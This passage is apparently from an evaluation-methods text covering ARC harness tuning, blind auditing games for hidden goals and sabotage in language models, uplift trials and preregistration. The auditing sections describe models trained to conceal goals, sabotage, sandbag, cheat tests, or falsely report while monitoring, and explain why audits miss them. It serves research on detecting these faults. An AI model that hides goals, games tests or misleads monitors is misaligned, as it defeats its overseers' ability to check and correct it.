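She can avoid this by randomly dividing the tasks into development and test sets before she starts. She tunes prompts, tools and time limits as much as she likes on the development tasks, while a colleague keeps the test tasks. Once she has chosen a harness, she stops changing it, and the colleague runs it once on the test tasks. In this example, the result would be about 38%. If she then uses the model's failures on those tasks to improve the harness, she needs new test tasks for the improved version.

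Research on the ARC tests often lacks this separation. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) acknowledges that its authors chose their main settings on the same 400 public tasks they used for later comparisons. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. It warns that these scores apply only to the public set, partly because two of the models were released after the games and may have been trained on them. A prize-winner in the 2026 competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games had not reliably predicted leaderboard results.

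The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that scores typically fell by 10–20% from public to private ARC tasks, but only 13 of 66 papers reported both scores. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones, so a system would do worse on them even if nobody had tuned it to the public ones. Dividing tasks at random avoids this problem, because the public and private sets then differ in difficulty only by chance.

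A held-out result also applies only to the harness that produced it. The evaluator in the example can report that the model succeeds on at least about 38% of such tasks, within the margin of error for 100 tasks, but she can't rule out a higher score with a different harness. If OpenAI had stopped at the official harness, an equally careful test of Sol on new public-style games might have given about 13%, even though two ordinary settings were enough to reach 38%. For a dangerous ability, she should record how many harnesses she tried, how long she worked on them, and whether the score was still rising when she stopped.

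## Auditors who are not told what was planted in a model

When an audit finds no hidden goal in an AI model, usually nobody knows whether the goal doesn't exist or the auditors missed it. Researchers avoid this problem in an *auditing game* by planting a goal or fault themselves. One team trains a model to have a particular goal or fault, then gives the model to auditors without telling them what was planted. The auditors investigate and submit a conclusion, which the team compares with what it planted.

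The planted fault is the outcome, and the auditors' conclusion is a blind prediction of it. In the GPT-5.4 study, the outcome was only as reliable as the automated graders that measured it. The organisers of an auditing game know the outcome more directly, but they still have to check that the training worked. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a preregistered criterion to screen 13 models with planted faults from a public collection. Only seven clearly showed the fault they were supposed to have, so an auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right.

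### Four teams and one hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed auditing games as a way to validate audits. They trained a model to write whatever a *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training, would rate highly, and not to admit this planted goal.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes four teams that looked for the goal planted in a model without knowing what it was. Three of them found it. Some of the evidence came from inside the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams used a sparse autoencoder, among other techniques. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into many features, which often correspond to recognisable topics, and lets an auditor see which are active while the model answers.

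Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, even if the teams were equally skilled and had the same tools. All four teams also looked for the same goal in the same model, so the game is weak evidence of how well they would find a different goal. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a game in which auditors could not tell from models' answers alone which ones were deliberately underperforming.

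After the 2025 game, Anthropic's researchers studied auditing techniques on the same model, now knowing its goal. In one technique from the paper, user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message may reveal something the model learned in training but would not include in its replies as an assistant.

An open study like this can explain why a technique works or fails, but it can't show whether an auditor would have recognised a clue without knowing the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues give an example from a model that cheats on programming problems by writing code that only produces the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knows the fault can see that these features point towards it, but the AI agents auditing the model asked general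 questions about puzzles and coding and missed it.

Szablewski and colleagues planted harmless quirks in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. To score some tools, they had an AI investigator that did not know the quirk read the tool's output and write a hypothesis, which a judge then compared with the actual quirk. For other tools, a judge that knew the quirk searched the output for related words.

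A judge told what to look for will find some related words by chance. The researchers estimated how many by having each judge look for its quirk in models that had a different one, for instance by looking for submarines in a model with false beliefs about baking cakes. One of the tools scored this way often did no better than chance. Without that check, the open scoring would have made the tool look more useful than it was.

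### Replacing the human auditors

A human auditor can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards she knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly, each time starting without the answer. In the original game, a single agent found the planted goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten faults planted in other models, although a human had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

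The investigating agents did not know the hidden goal, but their developers did. Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game, and acknowledges that the results may therefore be unrepresentative, despite its precautions. Even though an agent reaches its conclusion blind, a developer who knows the answer can favour prompts and tools that lead towards it.

AuditBench is a larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 faults, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. They used four combinations of training methods for each fault, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. The table gives the overall success rates for some of these sets of tools.

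| Tool added to ordinary conversation | What it does | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | Has the model continue a text outside any chat | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Fixes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies records of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
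| Honesty steering | Alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that writes many different prompts for the tool. Without the helper, text completion, persona sampling and prefilling did no better than ordinary conversation. Agents given text completion without the helper never tried it in two thirds of their runs. A tool that is able to reveal a fault can therefore still add nothing to an audit.

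Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation.

All these rates are generous because the agent could submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted fault. The other nine carried no penalty, whereas in a real audit someone would have to investigate them.

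### Whether the tools had seen the test

Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of the 56 models, covering six faults, to develop their tools. At least some of these 12 also appear in the results. One of them, a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, is among the successes the researchers highlight. The agent found this fault in one of 16 runs with ordinary conversation and in eight with a sparse autoencoder.

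Another highlighted success is better evidence because its fault was not among the six. The model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation, but with persona sampling and the helper, the agent found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

All 12 development models came from the half of the collection with weaker training against confessing. In that half, tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents describing their fault, and made little difference for the others. In the half with stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 points. This difference may come from the stronger training or from tuning on the development models, because the halves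 differ in both respects. Sheshadri and colleagues published the results for every model, so a reader could recalculate the rates without the 12 development models.

### Planted and natural faults

A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this leaves traces in the model's internal activity, from which an AI investigator can often identify the training goal, even when the model is processing apparently unrelated text. It concludes that these traces are "artificially strong" compared with those of realistic training, which has many goals and varied data.

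Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way a quirk is planted in a model affects how easily it can be found. They adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, then tried to identify the quirk from the models' internal activity. More realistic training often made this harder. The investigator identified the quirk 16.3% of the time on average in models that had acquired it indirectly, from another model's answers, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. An auditing tool's success rate therefore depends partly on how the team planted the quirk, even if the auditor knows nothing about the method.

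Greater realism does not always make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and measured how much of the original model's ability each one had kept. Among models with the racial bias, a tool that reads internal activity picked up more information about the bias in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it picked up less in those with better conversational ability (−0.40).

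The auditing agent in this study also received ten of the model's answers that were affected by the bias. The audits therefore resemble the semi-blind stage of the burning-pan exercise. They test whether an auditor can explain suspicious answers, but not whether she would have found them.

The most direct remedy is to test auditing methods on natural faults that somebody else has found. Kane and colleagues did this with a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that sometimes outputs false claims of having run code. Other researchers had found this fault through a large search for prompts that trigger odd behaviour. Kane and colleagues trained a small, randomly chosen part of the model on examples of the fault, because they expected a model to learn it more easily if it already had the tendency.

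When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, false claims about code reached 64% of the level seen when all the parameters were trained. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two faults that the search had not found. This is encouraging, but they knew which fault to expect. An auditor using the method would have to suspect a fault before she could write the examples.

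### Auditors who know that something is there

In the 2025 game, every team could assume that the model had a hidden goal. A team that suspected everything risked wasting time, but it could not mistakenly report a hidden goal in a model that had none. Real auditors can make that mistake, so their false alarms matter as well as their misses.

Kane and colleagues trained five models with hidden faults and five matching models without them, then tried ten ways of provoking a confession from each. Both groups displayed the faults at indistinguishable rates, so these techniques were useless for telling them apart. In AuditBench, honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time pursuing these admissions.

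In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind auditing game at Anthropic with five models. They trained three to sabotage the company's work, without teaching them to hide the sabotage from auditors, and gave the other two no such training. An automated agent tested all five. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the agent's reports and transcripts.

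Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model, though both innocent models aroused some suspicion. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if the guesser knew there were three saboteurs. This is good evidence that the audit can catch saboteurs that don't hide, but two innocent models are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate.

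The automated agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues could explain this once they knew the answers. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost it when summarising thousands of them. The researchers also found a prompt, which Bowman had missed, that led one saboteur to state its plan.

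### When hidden faults are rare

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured false alarms more systematically, using models that customers of an AI company have trained further on their own data. An AI agent audited eight models with harmful training and five with ordinary training, 20 times each, and gave every audit a risk score. When the agent had all the tools available and the score threshold produced false alarms in 1% of audits of ordinary models, it detected the harmful ones 56.2% of the time.

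Suppose a company checks 10,000 customised models a year with this detector, and 10 of them have a hidden fault. It will catch about six of the 10. It will also flag 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 innocent models. Only about one alarm in 19 will be genuine, although the detector is wrong about just 1% of innocent models. In general:

share of alarms that are genuine = h · b / [h · b + f · (1 − b)]

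Here h is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the share of models with a fault. The table applies the formula to two of the thresholds for which Egler and colleagues report results.

| Share of models with a fault | Genuine alarms if f = 1% and h = 56.2% | Genuine alarms if f = 5% and h = 60.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62%, as in the experiment | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 86% | 57% |
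| 1% | 36% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% |

Nearly every alarm in the experiment was genuine because most of the models were harmful. In the original auditing game, every model was harmful, so no alarm could be false. A company can't apply these figures to its own models without some idea of how common hidden faults are among them, which is usually what it hopes to learn from the audits.

The 1% is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. The true rate could be as high as 5%. If it were, and one model in 100 had a fault, the share of alarms that are genuine would fall from 36% to 10%. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that one false alarm, the same tools detected only 6.2% of the harmful models. The 100 audits also covered only five ordinary models, and repeated audits of one model tend to go wrong in the same way. To show that fewer than 1% of ordinary models cause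 a false alarm, researchers would need to audit about 300 different ones without a false alarm.

A company could audit each flagged model again, which would remove many false alarms if the second audit made different mistakes. A human who reads the evidence is probably a more independent check than another run of the same agent. Audits can also miss faults. If an auditor thinks a model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, a clean result from a detector that finds 56.2% of faults lowers that chance only to about 5%.

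The organisers of a game also find it hard to be sure that an alarm is false, because they know which faults they planted but not which faults the model already had. Egler and colleagues attribute some of their agent's errors to weaknesses that ordinary training had accidentally introduced into the supposedly harmless models. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, one of the models with no planted fault gave a clearly false and misleading report when asked to monitor another system.

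## Expert forecasts compared with trials and test scores

Audits and benchmarks examine a model by itself, but many decisions depend on how much it helps the person using it, for example whether it lets a beginner do laboratory work that used to require training. Researchers can measure this with a *randomised trial*, in which chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. In two recent trials, researchers also collected experts' forecasts, which readers can compare with the results.

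### METR's trial of experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers worked on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The trial had four steps:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from her project, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take more than about two hours.
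2. She forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether she could use AI on that task.
4. She did the work, usually recorded her screen, and reported how long she had spent, including on any changes a reviewer asked for.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this formula:

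log T = α + β · A + δ · log F + ε

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. Including F corrects for differences in difficulty between tasks. The developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the toss could not have influenced them. Allowing AI multiplies the expected time by e^β. The estimate of β was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, partly because the tasks with AI were slightly harder. The size of the estimated slowdown depended on the formula, but all the versions the researchers tried showed a slowdown.

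The table converts the forecasts and the result into minutes, for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Who | When they made the estimate | Minutes with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34 economists | Part-way through the trial | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | Part-way through the trial | 62 |
| The developers | Before each coin toss | 76 |
| The developers | After the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | | 119 |

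The developers' forecasts were a priori, since nobody had started the tasks. The experts' forecasts were blind, since some of the data already existed when they answered but neither they nor METR knew the result. METR told the experts, in a long description of the trial, that 25% of the developers had used Cursor before, but the true figure was 44%. This mistake should have made the experts more cautious, so it doesn't explain their optimism.

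The developers' estimates after the trial are more surprising, because by then they had done the tasks and recorded how long each one took. But no developer did the same task both with and without AI, so to judge the effect they had to guess how long a task would have taken the other way.

The developers' forecasts still had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI did not slow the developers down on the tasks where they had expected it to save the most time. They seem to have known which tasks suited AI better but overestimated its benefit on nearly all of them.

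### What a recorded forecast adds

After reading about the developers and their projects, 88 experts predicted, on average, that AI would cut the time by more than a third. AI slowed the developers down instead. This is easy to explain in hindsight, because the developers knew their code better than any model could and their projects had high standards that AI-written code often failed to meet. Becker and colleagues found some evidence for both explanations, but the forecasts show that the result was not obvious beforehand.

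A result that contradicts forecasts needs, if anything, more scrutiny, because a fault in the experiment becomes a more plausible explanation. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, including faults in their own design. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not tell for the other ten. They warn that they had too little data for firm conclusions about subgroups.

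For example, one of these subgroups, developers with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, appeared to have only one member, who worked roughly 25% faster with AI. This suggested that the others needed more practice. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and adding him to the subgroup moved its estimated speedup to about zero.

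Readers can also overgeneralize a surprising result. METR (2025) worried that people would take the trial to mean that AI tools are not useful in general, although it had recently published research in which AI systems completed tasks that take people one to two hours. The forecasts likewise show only that experts were too optimistic about how much AI would help experienced developers on familiar projects.

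### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

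The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 60% of the time on four and nothing on the other six. The measured saving will be about 24% if she submits all ten, but zero if she holds back the four on which she expects AI to help. Developers' expectations were forecasts that METR could test in its first trial, but in the second they also influenced which tasks METR could measure.

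An analyst can try to correct for this afterwards, but has to guess at the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speedup of about 20% using values deliberately chosen to favour AI, and warns against treating this as a best guess. METR is considering several new designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Another option is to allow or forbid AI for all of a developer's work. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

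Surveys are much cheaper than trials. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast. The median estimate for the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

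The respondents also predicted that in March 2027 AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5. METR would like to ask the same people again later and compare their answers with the forecast. This would show whether they are consistent, but both numbers would be self-reports. If people overestimate the benefit by the same amount each time, their forecasts will look accurate.

### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

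AI companies worry that their models could help someone without training make a biological weapon. Models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI affected the performance of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate.

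The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. The participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples, and the staff received them in mixed batches.

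Researchers usually commit in advance to one main comparison, the *primary outcome*, so that they can't pick the most striking result later. Here it was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table shows this result and four others.

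| Analysis | When the researchers chose it | With AI | Internet only | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | Before unblinding, as the primary outcome | 5.2% | 6.6% | p = 0.759 |
| Growing cells | Before unblinding, as a secondary outcome | 68.8% | 55.3% | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, among regular attenders | Before unblinding, as a supporting analysis | 79.7% | 62.5% | p = 0.025 |
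| Success on a typical task, all five tasks pooled | Afterwards | | | 1.42 times as likely with AI (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Progress through 22 smaller steps | Exploratory | | | AI group ahead at 21 |

*Unblinding* is when the researchers learn which participants belonged to which group. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before the participants started, and registered a detailed statistical plan while it was under way. They made two changes that affected the primary outcome. After the laboratory work ended, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little DNA to reach that figure reliably. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers, because so few people had succeeded.

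The researchers made both changes before unblinding, so they could not have chosen them to favour one group. Lowering the threshold can still alter the comparison if, for example, AI helps people make small amounts of virus but not large ones. A reader would want the results under both thresholds to judge whether the change mattered.

The result for growing cells needs some caution, even though the researchers planned the analysis in advance. They tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 19%. The lowest p-value in the table also comes from an analysis of only the people who kept attending. If AI affected who stayed, the two groups of regular attenders would not be comparable.

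### How the pooled estimate works

With only nine successes on the primary outcome, Hong and colleagues could learn little from it about the size of the effect. They therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which has roughly this form:

log [p / (1 − p)] = aⱼ + uᵢ + bⱼ · A

Here p is the chance that participant i succeeds at task j. The value aⱼ measures how easy the task is, uᵢ is the participant's skill, A is 1 for a participant with AI and 0 otherwise, and bⱼ is the effect of AI on that task. The model assumes that the five effects vary around a common average, so results from tasks with many successes, such as growing cells, help estimate the effect on tasks with few, such as producing a virus.

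This borrowing reverses the apparent direction of the primary result. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely as those without it to complete the core tasks, but the statistical model's estimate of this ratio is 1.32. Both figures are imprecise, and the 1.32 depends on the assumption that AI helps with different tasks to a similar extent. The participants' experience gives some reason to doubt this assumption, since AI models gave them usable instructions for growing cells but often produced incorrect DNA sequences for the assembly task.

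For a typical task, including tasks outside the trial, the model estimates a ratio of 1.42. Its 95% *credible interval*, the range that contains the true ratio with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this model from four after seeing the results, but they chose it for how well it predicted held-out data, not for the size of the effect it estimated. The other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

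The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has completed the first four, so a few people who got started because of AI can put their group ahead at many steps.

### Weighing the results in a safety decision

The primary result is good evidence against a very large effect. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate was only about 2% to 13%.

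The same result is poor evidence against a smaller effect that could still be dangerous. Suppose AI doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting this increase. A company that read "no significant difference" as "no effect" would take a large risk.

For a safety decision, the company has to compare the costs of its possible mistakes. Suppose it must decide whether to keep strict safeguards on biology questions. Removing them when AI at least doubles a novice's chance of success would cost r times as much as keeping them needlessly. If q is the probability of such an effect, the company should keep the safeguards when:

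q · r > 1 − q, or equivalently q > 1 / (1 + r)

If r is 10, the company should keep its safeguards when q is above 9%. The trial's pooled estimate gives a rough value for q. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies about a 13% chance that the true ratio is 2 or more. The company should therefore keep the safeguards, even though the best estimate is well below 2 and the interval is consistent with no effect. If r were only 5, the threshold would be 17% and the company should not keep them.

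An after-the-fact estimate is good enough to justify a precaution that the company can reverse when better evidence arrives, but it is a weak basis for claiming that AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful. The interval is wide, and a different reasonable model could shift the figure. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A determined attacker might get more help from the same models.

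### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people about the trial before its results were known. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists, and *superforecasters*, who have a strong record of predicting events in many fields. The institute first heard about the trial in August 2025 and the laboratory work ended on 22 August, so the forecasts were probably blind rather than a priori.

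| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and the virologists did worst. Parry and colleagues suggest that skill at forecasting may matter more here than knowledge of the subject, but they call the result noisy. The ranking also depends on the statistic. The virologists greatly overestimated the novices' success rates, yet the ratio of their two median forecasts is the closest of the three to the trial's ratio, and almost equal to the 1.32 from the pooled model. A company that wants to know how much AI adds to the danger may care more about that ratio than about how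 many novices succeed without help.

Earlier forecasts might have improved the trial. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group, assuming success rates of 19% and 40%. With the superforecasters' medians of 8% and 16%, the same calculation gives about 280 per group. The researchers might not have been able to afford so many, but they would have known beforehand that a trial of the planned size would probably show no significant difference even if AI doubled the success rate.

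Parry and colleagues also examined how the trial changed forecasters' estimates of danger. Before learning the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a future trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and their median answer was 0.7%. Having answered in advance, they would find it harder to say that such a result changes nothing.

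### A virology test that AI passed early

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a written test. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would reach various levels of skill. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can find out what went wrong in a virology experiment.

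Most of the forecasters expected AI to match the best team of virologists on the test only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The forecasts were a priori with respect to o3's score because it did not exist when the forecasters answered. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The virologists' average comes from individual scores, so the institute needed a separate comparison with the best team to settle the forecast.

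The median expert also put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team on the test. AI then did so, which was better than forecasters had expected. The models that Hong and colleagues gave to their participants included o3, but the novices with AI did not complete the core tasks more often than those without it. A later panel had expected AI to help more in the laboratory than it did.

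This suggests that the weakest part of the forecast was the inference from test results to danger. Answering an expert's question about a failed experiment is different from helping a novice who may not know what to ask. The later panel still estimated the risk at 0.3% after o3 had passed the test and before its members heard about the trial. The two panels had different members and slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough. But if the earlier experts' estimate of 1.5% had accurately predicted how people would react, the later figure should have been higher.

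### Results about models that have been replaced

A trial takes months, and its results apply to the models its participants used. The developers in METR's first trial did most of their work in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus. In the biology trial, participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, so the treatment changed during the trial. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, and no participant had used either.

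The age of a trial matters most when one difficult step held everyone back. Participants had to complete all three core tasks, and the models often got the DNA sequences wrong. If newer models get them right, the share of novices who complete all three tasks could rise sharply, even if the models are no better at anything else. The old success rate would then be a poor guide to how novices would do with newer models, even if the researchers had registered and blinded the trial carefully.

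Older results can still help to interpret new test scores. The biology trial shows that models at o3's level on the virology test did not greatly increase novices' success under these conditions. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with several generations of models to see whether laboratory success rises with the test score, because one trial gives only a single data point.

Repeat trials would have to be much larger to detect gradual progress. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If 5% succeed without AI, a trial would need about 2,400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of distinguishing 7% from 5%. A repeat with 75 people per group would reliably detect only a large change, such as a rise in the AI group's success rate to 25%.

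Researchers could save time by testing one task instead of the whole sequence. More than half of the internet group grew cells, so a trial of that task alone could detect an increase from 55% to 70% with about 175 people per group. But success at growing cells is weak evidence of whether someone could produce a virus.

A repeat may also face the problem METR had in its second trial. In the 2025 biology trial, only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI for help, but future volunteers who routinely use AI may be less willing to spend eight weeks without it.

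## Preregistering tests for models that do not yet exist

Registering a plan for the biology trial constrained its researchers because nobody could secretly run an eight-week laboratory trial beforehand. A researcher testing a released language model can get a result alone, in seconds, for a few cents. She can try 40 prompts on Monday, find one that gives the answer she wants, register it on Tuesday and run it again on Wednesday. The comparison will be open because she knew the outcome when she registered, even though her registration is dated and complete and she followed it exactly.

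To show how much room researchers have to search for a favourable result, Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of mentioning it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. Some of this spread is presumably real, since models and questions differ. But a researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring, and readers would have taken the agreement for a robustness check.

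### Registering for the next release

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to prevent this. *P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Their protocol has four steps:

1. The researcher settles her prompts, settings and analysis using current models.
2. She registers them, along with a rule for which future models qualify.
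3. She waits for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. She runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

The test of the protocol used two tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. In one, a model labelled 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a human or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were written by AI. In the other, a model read 100 people's food logs for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. A dishonest researcher might want to show that a diet programme introduced between the two days had worked, but no such programme existed, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

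Thomas and colleagues ran both tasks under 11 configurations. Some used leading prompts, such as one that described polished wording as possible evidence of AI. Others changed only technical settings, such as the randomness of the model's output or whether it was given one review at a time or ten. They tested the configurations on 14 released models, registered the protocol on 25 March 2026, and then ran it on six models released later. The table counts only combinations of model and configuration that produced enough valid answers.

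| | Peer reviews | Food logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% |
| What counted as a false result | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False results, models before registration | 21 of 137 (15%) | 33 of 135 (24%) |
| False results, models after registration | 2 of 60 (3%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| False results that did not recur on the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
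| The same, from GPT-5.4 to the first new model | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

False results were easy to find by searching, since 11 of the 13 older models that gave usable answers produced them under at least one configuration in each task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled no reviews as AI-written when it read them one at a time, but labelled 11% to 13% as AI-written when it read them in batches of ten. If a researcher had preregistered one of the configurations that produced a false result, it would have failed to produce one in the next model about three times out of four.

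### How much of this is chance

The figure of roughly 73% should be compared with the rate expected by chance. Across all the models, 24% of the food-log results were false, so if a false result on one model did not help predict the result on the next, about 76% of false results would fail to recur. That is close to the 73% observed. For the reviews, the expected rate is 88%, but only 74% failed to recur, so some configurations seem to produce false results on more than one model.

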